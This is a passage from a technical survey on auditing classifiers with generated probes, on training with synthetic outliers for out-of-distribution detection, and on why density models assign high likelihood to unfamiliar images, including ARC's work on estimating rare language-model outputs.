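| | Stable Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| | Stable Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |

Stable Diffusion did much better on photographs and much worse on digits, perhaps because it had learned from colour pictures. The generators differ in design as well as in training data, so the experiment can't show how much the wider data helped. It also didn't test whether the images came from gaps in the classifier's data.

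Merabishvili and colleagues studied a setting that affects validity within a single generator. *Truncation* moves each latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

Setting $\psi=1$ changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. For each value, two assessors judged the validity of 25 images that changed a classifier's answer. On MNIST, lowering $\psi$ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of valid images from 11 to 20 and the valid failures per 100 starting codes from 2.2 to 4.4. Diversity, measured as the average visual difference between the valid images, fell by about a fifth. On CIFAR-10, the number of valid images rose from 13 to 17 and the valid failures per 100 codes from 4.7 to 10.7, while diversity fell by a tenth. At $\psi=0.5$, the MNIST count dropped to 17, but with samples this small that could easily be chance.

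Truncation has a milder form of the density filter's problem, because it moves every probe towards what is most common in the generator's training data. An auditor who truncates probes should then remeasure their distance from the training data, since they may no longer lie in the gap.

### Where the correct labels come from

A valid probe has a correct answer, but someone still has to determine it. Test generators usually assume that an altered image keeps its original label. In Riccio and Tonella's study, only 58% of SINVAD's valid digits and 9% of its valid house numbers did. All of these valid images had changed the classifier's answer, so in many of the apparent errors the classifier may have correctly identified a new digit.

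At least two people who know the field should label each probe without seeing the classifier's answer, and "none of these" should be one of their options. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) automates a similar check for models that answer questions about images. A second model of this type first checks whether an altered input still has its original answer, without access to the tested model's output. It then checks whether that output is wrong. The second model confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, and people agreed with about 89% to 95% of the confirmed ones they checked.

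That is accurate enough to reduce the human work, but the second model may have the same blind spots as the tested one. The procedure also examines only cases where the tested model's answer differs from the original answer, so it misses errors where an alteration changes the correct answer but the model keeps giving the old one.

For some tasks, nobody can label a generated probe. A radiologist can say what a generated X-ray resembles, but there is no patient whose biopsy could show whether a shadow on it is a tumour. A generated patient record has no outcome either. The data team can still use such probes to decide which real cases to look for, but the labels have to come from those cases.

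### Right, wrong or unsure

Before testing, the auditor should set a confidence threshold, for example the level above which the classifier is right 99% of the time on held-out real inputs. Suppose the auditor then runs the classifier on the 80 valid probes of waterbirds on grass. It is confident and right on 10 of them, confident and wrong on 55, and its confidence is below the threshold on the other 15.

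The 10 confident right answers need no action. If nearly all 80 answers had been confident and right, the classifier would probably generalise to waterbirds on grass, and the data team could focus its effort elsewhere.

Fixing the 55 confident wrong answers requires new training data. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers would not catch any of them. Until the developers have the data, they can sometimes write a rule based on the features that define the gap, such as one that sends every patient over 80 on dialysis to a doctor.

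For the 15 low-confidence answers, a refusal rule that leaves the decision to a person when confidence is below the threshold is enough. If such inputs are common, collecting new data may be less work than referring them to people. But if people also can't agree on the label, the input is ambiguous and more data will not help much.

Before ordering new data, the auditor should check that the gap, rather than distortion by the generator, caused the errors. Duan and colleagues found that just encoding and decoding an image changed the tested model's answer for 4% to 9% of the images they used. If the classifier gets 8% of the probes wrong and 7% of real test images passed through the same generator, the gap accounts for very few of the probe errors.

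For a missing combination, the auditor should also test each part separately. Duan and colleagues altered an image, the question about it, or both. They attributed a failure to the combination only if the model had answered correctly for the original and for each change alone. For waterbirds on grass, the controls are generated waterbirds on water and generated landbirds on grass. If the classifier also fails on waterbirds on water, adding photographs taken on grass may not fix the problem. In 8% of the apparent failures with both changes, the two changes together altered the correct answer although neither did alone, so people have to label the combination itself.

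### What 300 correct answers establish

Suppose the auditor draws 300 valid probes from a gap at random, and the classifier gets all of them right. If its true error rate on such probes were 1%, the chance of this result would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049.$$

An auditor who finds no errors in 300 probes can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For $n$ probes without an error, the exact upper limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes without an error. A single error among 300 probes raises the limit to about 1.6%.

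This calculation assumes independent probes. If the auditor made ten slight variations of each of 30 images, the 300 probes could be worth little more than 30 independent ones, for which the limit is 9.5%. The calculation also doesn't apply to probes found by searching for failures. And if people discarded the probes that were hard to label, the limit applies only to the easy ones.

Even with perfect sampling, the limit applies only to the distribution that produced the probes. Suppose 1% of the generated waterbirds on grass appear at dusk, but half of the real ones do, and the classifier gets every dusk picture wrong. Its error rate is 1% on the probes and at least 50% in use. An auditor who tests 300 probes would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no errors.

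Let $q(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ among the probes and $p(x)$ its probability among real inputs from the gap. If $p(x)$ is never more than $c$ times $q(x)$, the real error rate is at most $c$ times the error rate on the probes. In the example, $c$ is 50, so even if the error rate on the probes is at most 1%, the real error rate could be as high as 50%. An auditor can't estimate $c$ without real inputs from the gap, which are missing. If the generator can't produce some of the real inputs, no finite $c$ exists, and the error rate on the probes puts no limit on the real error rate.

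### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to turn up even in a large random sample. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that drawing $n$ inputs is a poor way to detect probabilities below $1/n$. *Importance sampling* instead draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours likely failures, and then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the distribution of interest,

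$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1(\text{failure at }x)\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is one if the model fails and zero otherwise. Each failure counts for less the more $q$ over-represents it.

The shell of rare latent codes in the previous section, which random sampling hits about once in 10,000 attempts, provides an example. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 codes at random from inside the shell, and 20 of the resulting images cause errors. Each code has a weight $p/q$ of 1/10,000, so the estimate is

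$$\frac{20}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=2\times10^{-6}.$$

Ordinary sampling would need 500,000 images on average to find one such failure. The estimate leaves out all failures outside the shell, because $q$ is zero there. The rate of two in a million is also for images drawn from the generator's distribution $p$, so the rate in real use may differ.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety, studies a general version of this problem. It is interested in behaviour so harmful that a single occurrence during a model's use would be unacceptable. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task as estimating

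$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[C(M(x))=1]$$

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling. Here $M$ is the model, $\mathcal D$ the distribution of inputs, and $C$ a program that checks whether an output is a failure.

ARC's experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was that the model gave a particular token the highest probability of coming next. For each of eight input distributions, ARC selected 256 tokens for which this event had a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. It had measured these probabilities by very extensive sampling. Each method then had a budget of about 65,000 model runs. With ordinary sampling, even the most common of these events would occur less than once on average in that many runs.

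Two of the methods used importance sampling. One sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target token's logit. The other was a random walk through whole inputs that favoured those with a high target logit, much like the search for chosen confidences in the previous section. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, where ARC thinks interactions between tokens matter more.

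The other two methods, which ARC calls *activation extrapolation*, work without finding any failures. The simpler one records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a bell curve to these differences, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the shortfall is zero. The second splits the model's final internal representation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 1,000 real samples into a million artificial ones.

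Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by the method that recombines parts. The bell curve method was barely better than a constant guess. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. ARC's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

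To use these methods on a classifier, an auditor needs a program $C$ that recognises wrong answers without a person. This is possible if every confident answer in a region is known to be wrong. For example, Booth and colleagues ran an experiment with different digits for the classifier and the generator, where $C$ could check whether confidence exceeded 99%. ARC suggests using a generative model as the input distribution in future work, but its own tests covered only inputs with independent tokens and single-token outputs.

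## Training a classifier on generated outliers

If an audit finds a gap where the developers have no labelled data, or where the inputs have no correct answer, they can train the classifier to be unsure about those inputs. They add outliers to the training set and change the loss to reward low confidence on them. This suits invalid inputs, such as a smear of feathers. With valid inputs, such as a waterbird on grass, it makes the classifier unsure about images it could have classified correctly, so labelled probes are more useful as ordinary training examples than as outliers.

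### A generator aimed at the edge of the data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled examples. The second is a *KL divergence* that measures how far the classifier's probabilities on outliers are from $\mathcal U$, which gives every class the same probability. With two classes, the divergence is 0 for an even split, 0.51 if one class gets 90% and 1.61 if one class gets 99%. The number $\beta$ sets how much the outliers count.

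Lee and colleagues tested where the outliers should lie using two clusters of points in a square from −50 to 50 on both axes. With 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the classifier was still overconfident right next to the clusters. With 100 outliers from the inner square between −20 and 20, its confidence was low everywhere except at the clusters, even far outside the inner square. They concluded that low confidence at the edge of the data might spread outwards, so outliers near the edge could be enough.

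They then changed a GAN so that it would generate such outliers. In the joint objective, $G$ is the generator, $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights:

$$\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)]}_{\text{(a)}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x))]}_{\text{(b)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]}_{\text{(c)}}.$$

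Term (a) trains the classifier on real examples. Term (b) makes the classifier less confident on generated examples, and also rewards the generator for producing inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. Term (c) is the ordinary GAN loss, which rewards the generator for inputs that the discriminator classifies as real. Term (c) therefore keeps the generated examples close to the data while term (b) keeps them away from the middle of each class, so they should end up at the edge. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. The discriminator's updates raise the objective, which invalidates Lee and colleagues' argument that training must converge because it steadily lowers the objective.

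With the joint method, FPR@95 on photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes fell from 86% to 61% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 54% to 1% for a classifier of house numbers. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. However, Lee and colleagues chose $\beta$ and other settings using 1,000 images from each collection of outliers they tested on, which a developer can't do without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

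### Why low confidence need not spread

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether a classifier trained to have low confidence on outliers near the data also has low confidence farther away. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and placed training outliers close to both clusters. They tested the classifier on points across a 100-by-100 square. It was highly confident at many points far from both clusters, so no confidence threshold could separate familiar points from unfamiliar ones.

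A one-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose the left class lies between −2 and −1, the right class lies between 1 and 2, and the developers add outliers at 3. The difference between the two logits is 10 at $x=2$, in favour of the right class, and training pushes it to 0 at $x=3$. If the network continues in a straight line, the difference is −10 at $x=4$. The classifier then gives the left class a probability of 0.99995, although that class's data lie between −2 and −1. For the two classes to remain equally likely beyond 3, the difference would have to level off at zero, but there are no training examples in that region to make it do so.

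This fits the earlier theorem that ReLU networks become confident far from the data. A network can avoid such confidence only if at least two classes tie for the steepest logit in every outermost region, and the confidence loss does not enforce these ties. Lee and colleagues may have got better results because their outliers filled a whole square around the clusters. When Vernekar and colleagues spread training outliers over the full test square, the confidence loss worked for them too. Filling the space is easy in two dimensions but impossible in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

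Vernekar and colleagues instead recommend adding a *reject class* for all outliers. In the one-feature example, suppose the reject logit is 10 below the highest other logit at $x=2$ and 10 above it at $x=3$. If the difference is linear, the reject logit is 30 above at $x=4$, so the classifier gives the reject class an even higher probability there. In their experiment, a classifier trained with a reject class and outliers near the clusters correctly rejected the distant test points. This result is not guaranteed, and neither approach was clearly better when the outliers were spread over the full square.

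Lee and colleagues had also tried a reject class, with worse results. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the classifier rejected 99.6% of house numbers but 0.0% of two other collections of photographs and 0.0% of random noise. A classifier trained with the confidence loss rejected about 10% of the photographs and 3% of the noise. A reject class seems to need outliers that surround the data, and house numbers do not surround photographs of animals and vehicles.

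The joint GAN doesn't reliably provide such outliers. Lee and colleagues showed that their generator follows the edge of the data, but they used a classifier that had already been trained on outliers from the surrounding area, so it contained information about where the edge was. Vernekar and colleagues trained the GAN and the classifier together from the start. Even after much tuning, the generated points had little variety and covered only part of the edge of a two-dimensional data set.

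Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's goal. They trained it to produce inputs that the discriminator classifies as fake but the classifier labels with high confidence. On handwritten characters, it produced clean fragments, while the generator of Lee and colleagues produced nearly complete characters. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, AUROC was about 12% higher on average than with Lee's method. The method concentrates training on inputs where confidence is too high, but its loss still pushes probabilities towards an even split, so the objection of Vernekar and colleagues applies in regions where the generator produces no examples.

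### Outliers off the data surface and at its edge

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) replaces the GAN with a more systematic method. The method assumes that the images of each class lie near a thin, curved surface in input space. Moving along the surface might change a digit's slant or thickness, while most other changes to the pixels lead off it. An outlier can therefore lie just off the surface, or on the surface but at the edge of the region the data occupy.

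Both kinds come from a *conditional VAE*, which is a VAE that also receives the class label. Let $h$ be its encoder and $g$ its decoder. The matrix

$$J(x)=\left.\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|_{z=h(x)}$$

has one column per latent dimension, which gives the change in the decoded image when that dimension changes slightly. The columns are therefore the directions along the surface. To leave the surface, the method picks a random unit vector $v$ perpendicular to all of them and takes a step of random length $s$ between 0.1 and 1:

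$$\tilde x = x+s\,v\quad\text{with } J(x)^{\top}v=0 .$$

For outliers at the edge, the method fits a Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ to the latent codes of each class. It finds the distance $r$ within which 95% of the training codes lie, draws random codes at exactly that distance,

$$(z-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)=r^2,$$

and decodes them into images. All the outliers then go into a reject class.

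On an MNIST classifier tested with handwritten letters, Vernekar and colleagues' method had an FPR@95 of 1.6%, compared with 31.0% for the joint GAN method and 28.0% for an ordinary classifier. The GAN's outliers therefore didn't help on this test. The 1.6% is impressive, but Vernekar and colleagues chose some settings by checking performance on typed letters, which probably improved the result on handwritten ones.

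Results on classes withheld from the same data set were mixed. When the classifiers were trained on the digits 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9, the one trained with generated outliers had an FPR@95 of 23.0%, worse than the ordinary classifier's 18.2%. When they were trained on five classes of clothing and tested on the other five, it had an FPR@95 of 19.7%, much better than the ordinary classifier's 73.5%.

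The method also trains the classifier to reject some valid inputs. A step of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most people could still read the digit. At the edge, 5% of the real training codes lie farther out than the outliers. Covering every direction off the surface would also take many outliers, since an image with 784 pixels and eight latent dimensions has 776 such directions, but Vernekar and colleagues found that a few outliers were enough for their tests.

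### Training on noise

Noise is much easier to produce than images at the edge of the data. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixels. They then blurred the results and restored the contrast. During training, half of each batch consisted of noise. Their loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Bigr],$$

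where $p_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$, $z$ is a noise image and $u$ is an altered version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0$, the second term simply lowers the highest class probability on the noise itself. This is *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA). *Adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET) sets $\varepsilon=0.3$ and takes 40 small steps to find the altered image with the highest confidence, then lowers the confidence there.

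The table gives mean confidence for their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classroom photographs | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

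CEDA works on the noise it trained on but fails if someone searches near that noise for an input that gets a confident answer. ACET fixes this and cuts FPR@95 on house numbers from 78% to 12%, without raising the error on CIFAR-10's test images. But FPR@95 on CIFAR-100 barely changes, going from 71.5% to 71.1%. CIFAR-100 contains everyday photographs of other classes, which look much more like CIFAR-10 than like blurred noise. An auditor who tested this classifier only on house numbers would wrongly conclude that it had become less confident on unfamiliar images in general.

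Training on outliers mainly helps a classifier detect inputs that resemble them. Lee and colleagues also found this with real outliers. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the confidence loss and used house numbers as outliers, it detected 99.8% of house numbers but only 9.9% of photographs from TinyImageNet, slightly fewer than an ordinary classifier. But a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers detected practically all of the other photographs and all of the noise. House numbers look much alike, so varied photographs may be enough to teach a classifier to distinguish them from almost everything else. For a classifier of varied photographs, noise or a single narrow kind of outlier leaves most of the boundary around the training data unprotected.

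ACET doesn't remove the high confidence far from the data either. The CIFAR-10 classifier still became 99.9% confident on noise images when they were scaled up enough. The median factor required was 45, compared with 8 after ordinary training.

### Outliers in feature space

Many later methods generate feature vectors instead of images. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a covariance shared across classes. It samples vectors from each Gaussian and keeps only those with the lowest density as outliers, which go directly into the classifier's last layer.

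Training then uses the *energy* of the logits $f_k$,

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)} .$$

Unlike confidence, energy depends on the size of the logits as well as their differences. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of −10.0, and three zeros give −1.1. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the confidence unchanged. A small extra network learns to distinguish real features from outliers by their energy, and its loss also changes the features.

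These outliers lie quite close to the data. With 512 uncorrelated features, a typical draw from a Gaussian is about 22.6 standard deviations from the centre, and the farthest of 10,000 draws is only about 25 away. Du and colleagues tested the method on *object detectors*, which draw boxes around objects in a picture and name them. For a detector trained on the 20 object classes of the PASCAL VOC collection, FPR@95 on unfamiliar objects from another collection was 47.5% with this method, 60.9% with GAN-made outliers, and 56.9% with the energy score and no outliers.

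Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, dropped the assumption that features follow a Gaussian. Their method, NPOS, has three steps:

1. Find the training examples whose features are farthest from their $k$-th nearest neighbour, and treat them as the edge of the data.
2. Add random noise to the features of each of these examples to get several candidates.
3. Keep the candidate that is farthest from its own $k$-th nearest training example.

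The NPOS experiments started from CLIP, a large pretrained image and text model, and trained it further on 100 ImageNet classes. NPOS had an average FPR@95 of 5.8% on four other collections, compared with 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for ordinary training with confidence as the score. Only part of this gain comes from the outliers. Ordinary training reached 17.9% when inputs were scored by their distance to the training data, and NPOS also changes the classification loss so that the features of each class lie closer together.

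The steps for finding the edge can cause errors that matter for an audit. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a classifier that learns its classes in stages, warns that some of the outliers can lie among the training samples. The examples with the most distant neighbours are also likely to include rare but valid cases, such as the few photographs of waterbirds on grass. Training the classifier to reject vectors next to them could make it reject more inputs from the group that needs more data. People can't tell from looking at a feature vector whether it represents a valid input, so the checks from the previous section don't work here.

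### Outliers from diffusion models

Developers can use diffusion models to generate outliers as images that people can inspect. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) introduced Dream-OOD, which learns to represent training images in the space that Stable Diffusion uses for text prompts. It then picks new points in that space, and the diffusion model turns them into images, so nobody has to describe an outlier in words. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) argues that such methods use only rough heuristics to locate the edge of the data, and tries to locate it more precisely.

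Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GOOD* that a small change in the prompt space can change the image unpredictably. The result may be unrelated to the original class or look just like a training image. Their method steers the denoising process directly. At every step, it estimates the finished image, runs the classifier on it and calculates how to change the image to raise its energy. A second version increases the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example in feature space. The prompt names one of the familiar classes, so an outlier might be a hen with a distorted comb and claws. Gao and colleagues mix 25 combinations of step sizes, because outliers too close to the data are indistinguishable from it and those too far away are too easy to reject.

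The comparison of these methods used 100 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-34 classifier. The average covers four collections of unfamiliar images, one of which consists of textures.

| Outliers used in training | Average FPR@95 | FPR@95 on textures | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with energy as the score | 48.7% | 63.8% | 87.6% |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 85.4% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
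| VOS | 49.0% | 66.1% | 87.5% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 54.0% | 87.5% |
| *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | 33.9% | 44.8% | 87.2% |
| GOOD | 17.7% | 19.5% | 87.2% |

In this comparison, VOS does not improve on the energy score alone, and NPOS does far worse than the 5.8% it reached with CLIP. Much of that earlier success probably came from CLIP's broad pretraining.

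GOOD's 17.7% also overstates what its outliers contribute. With energy as the score, they lower FPR@95 from 48.7% to 30.8%, which is still the best result among the image methods. The further drop to 17.7% comes from a new score that combines energy with distance in feature space. The weight of each depends on how much the distances across the whole test set differ from those of held-out familiar images. A classifier in use typically has no such test set because it gets its inputs one at a time.

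Training on diffusion outliers also improves detection much more in some regions than in others. Gao and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion is poor at generating images with features like those in the texture collection, and all the image methods do worse than NPOS on that collection. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, outliers from a 512-by-512-pixel version of Stable Diffusion cut FPR@95 from 31% to under 1% on one collection of scenes, but left it at about 65% on another.

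### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

Object detectors learn to treat everything outside their known classes as background, so a detector may draw no box around a sofa on the road. Lowering the detector's confidence can't fix this, and VOS can't catch it because it scores only boxes that the detector has already drawn.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues present SynOE-OD, a method for training object detectors on generated outliers. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used Stable Diffusion to paint them into real street photographs, either in place of a known object or on an empty stretch of road. A separate detector that accepts text descriptions then checked each painted object and corrected its bounding box. The main training set had 10,702 photographs with 15,604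 painted outliers. They trained detectors on these photographs with one additional class for all unfamiliar objects, much like the reject class.

The tests used real photographs of unusual objects. Average precision, the measure used, rises when a detector finds more objects and when fewer of its boxes are wrong. The best SynOE-OD detector for each of three test sets scored 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the strongest earlier method. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training photographs, SynOE-OD found 474 of 557 real obstacles on roads, and VOS found 16.

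Of the 90 kinds of object on ChatGPT's list, 20 also appear in the test photographs. To see whether the detectors had merely learned these, Ilyas and colleagues removed them and trained again. For one detector, average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. For another, it fell from 29.2% to 25.6% on one test set, but removing 20 kinds that did not overlap instead lowered it to 25.1%. The loss therefore seems to come from having fewer and less varied outliers. The detectors can find unfamiliar objects of kinds that weren't among their training outliers.

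The setting matters more. The detectors did best on small, isolated obstacles seen from a vehicle, which many of the painted scenes show. They did worse on a collection of web photographs with other viewpoints and dense groups, such as a flock of sheep. No training image contained more than three outliers. In the comparison with VOS, SynOE-OD found 57% of the unusual objects in this collection. An ordinary detector found 61% when Ilyas and colleagues counted any box it drew, but it raised over five times as many false alarms.

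Painting errors also put wrong labels in the training data. When asked to replace a car with a penguin, Stable Diffusion sometimes painted another car, which would then be labeled "unfamiliar". Ilyas and colleagues found 1,307 such cars, and restoring the original images raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Even with these corrections, outlier training lowered average precision over the known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%, with the largest losses for bicycles and trailers. Using a quarter of the outliers gave most of the benefit and lowered average precision by less than half a point. Outlier training can also lower accuracy on valid inputs from a shifted distribution, which a test on familiar images won't show.

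### Learning the generator's traces

A classifier can reject generated outliers without learning anything about unfamiliar content. Generators often leave traces, such as overly smooth surfaces or blended edges, and these may be easier to learn than the difference between a known and an unknown object. The classifier would then reject new images from the same generator but accept real photographs from regions the training data miss.

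*Fake It Till You Make It* (2022) describes this as a general tendency of deep networks, and gives it as a reason to use outliers without visible artefacts. It generates outliers with a diffusion model whose training was stopped early, so that the images resemble the familiar data without quite matching them. These worked much better than outliers from GANs. This result fits the explanation, but GAN outliers may also do worse because they lack variety. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) replaced such diffusion images with random draws from a single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the familiar data. Detection was about 0.2% better on average, so realistic outliers gave no advantage there.

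The street scenes provide a better test. Whenever the second detector found that Stable Diffusion had replaced a car with another car, Ilyas and colleagues restored the original. Nearly every painted object left in the training set was therefore an outlier, so an outlier detector could have done well in training by recognizing only the traces of painting. Yet it found 85% of the obstacles in real photographs, which contain no painted objects, so it must have learned more than the traces. The traces may still have reduced its accuracy. Keeping some repainted cars in the training set, labeled "car", would have removed the shortcut.

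Evidence that classifiers learn these traces is thus mostly indirect, but an auditor can check a particular classifier. The auditor can pass held-out familiar images through the generator, as in the earlier checks for distortion. If the classifier rejects 5% of the originals and 40% of the copies, it is probably reacting to the generator. The auditor can also compare its rejection rates on generated and real images of the same unfamiliar object. Probes for testing the gap after outlier training should preferably be real images, or else come from a different generator. A classifier that has learned the first generator's traces would reject that generator's probes whatever they showed.

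## Using a density model of the inputs to flag gaps

Training on outliers protects a classifier mainly against inputs like those the developers generated, whereas a density model needs no outliers. The developers fit a probability density $p(x)$ to the training inputs, ignoring the labels, and withhold the classifier's answer where the density is low. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed measuring the novelty of inputs this way to show that a network would stay reliable in industrial use, and tested the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

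The usual rule accepts an input if $p(x)>\lambda$, with $\lambda$ set so that, for example, 95% of familiar inputs pass. It flags the rest because a low density means that the classifier probably saw few examples nearby. This often works when the input is a few sensor readings, but it can fail completely for images.

### Higher densities for unfamiliar images

Several kinds of neural network can estimate the density of an image, which papers usually call its *likelihood*. A *normalizing flow* is an invertible network $f$ that turns images into codes with a standard normal distribution $p_Z$. Its log density is

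$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the last term measures how much $f$ stretches the volume around $x$. An *autoregressive* model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A VAE gives an approximate value.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They report *bits per dimension*, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density more than $10^{990}$ times higher for the house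 numbers.

A Glow model trained on images of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing (1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958, where fewer bits mean higher density). PixelCNN and a VAE made the same error. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. Stopping training early wouldn't help either, because a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images throughout training.

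Flagging high densities instead of low ones would fix these cases but make others fail. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, and 0.987 for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. Reversing the rule would change these to 0.937 and 0.013.

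Models trained on CIFAR-10 also never generate house numbers. Any explanation has to account for both the high density the models assign to house numbers and their absence from the models' samples.

### Why simple images score well

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the high densities that models give to some out-of-distribution images by the spread of pixel values. Suppose a density model for one feature is a standard normal distribution that matches the training data, and other data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The average log density is $-0.92-v/2$, where $v$ is the variance of the data being scored. The other data therefore score higher on average than the training data, at −1.04 compared with −1.42.

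For a flow that stretches volume equally everywhere, they derive a similar approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\log p]\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c}\alpha_c^2\,\bigl(V_c^{\text{train}}-V_c^{\text{other}}\bigr).$$

Here $V_c$ is the total pixel variance in colour channel $c$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the codes, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the network's weights. Since $\alpha_c^2$ can't be negative, the variances alone determine the sign. SVHN's variances are 11% to 21% lower than CIFAR-10's, so the formula predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever weights the flow has learned. The formula is a rough approximation that assumes equal means, but an experiment supports it, since reducing the contrast of images raised their density for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

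Serrà and colleagues gave a related explanation in 2020, based on image complexity. A model can easily predict pixels that resemble their neighbours, so smooth images get high densities. An image of a single colour is the extreme case, at only 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training images, such as those shared by house numbers and photographs of trucks.

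Complexity predicts fairly well which images will score too high. It doesn't explain why the model never generates them.

### High density with almost no probability

A region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, so a dense region can have almost no probability if it is small enough. The standard example is a Gaussian with 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log density is a constant minus $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$, so it is highest at the centre. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre is about 1,000, so nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 31.6$ from it. The log density at the centre is about 500 *nats* (units of the natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, which makes the density there about $10^{217}$ times higher.

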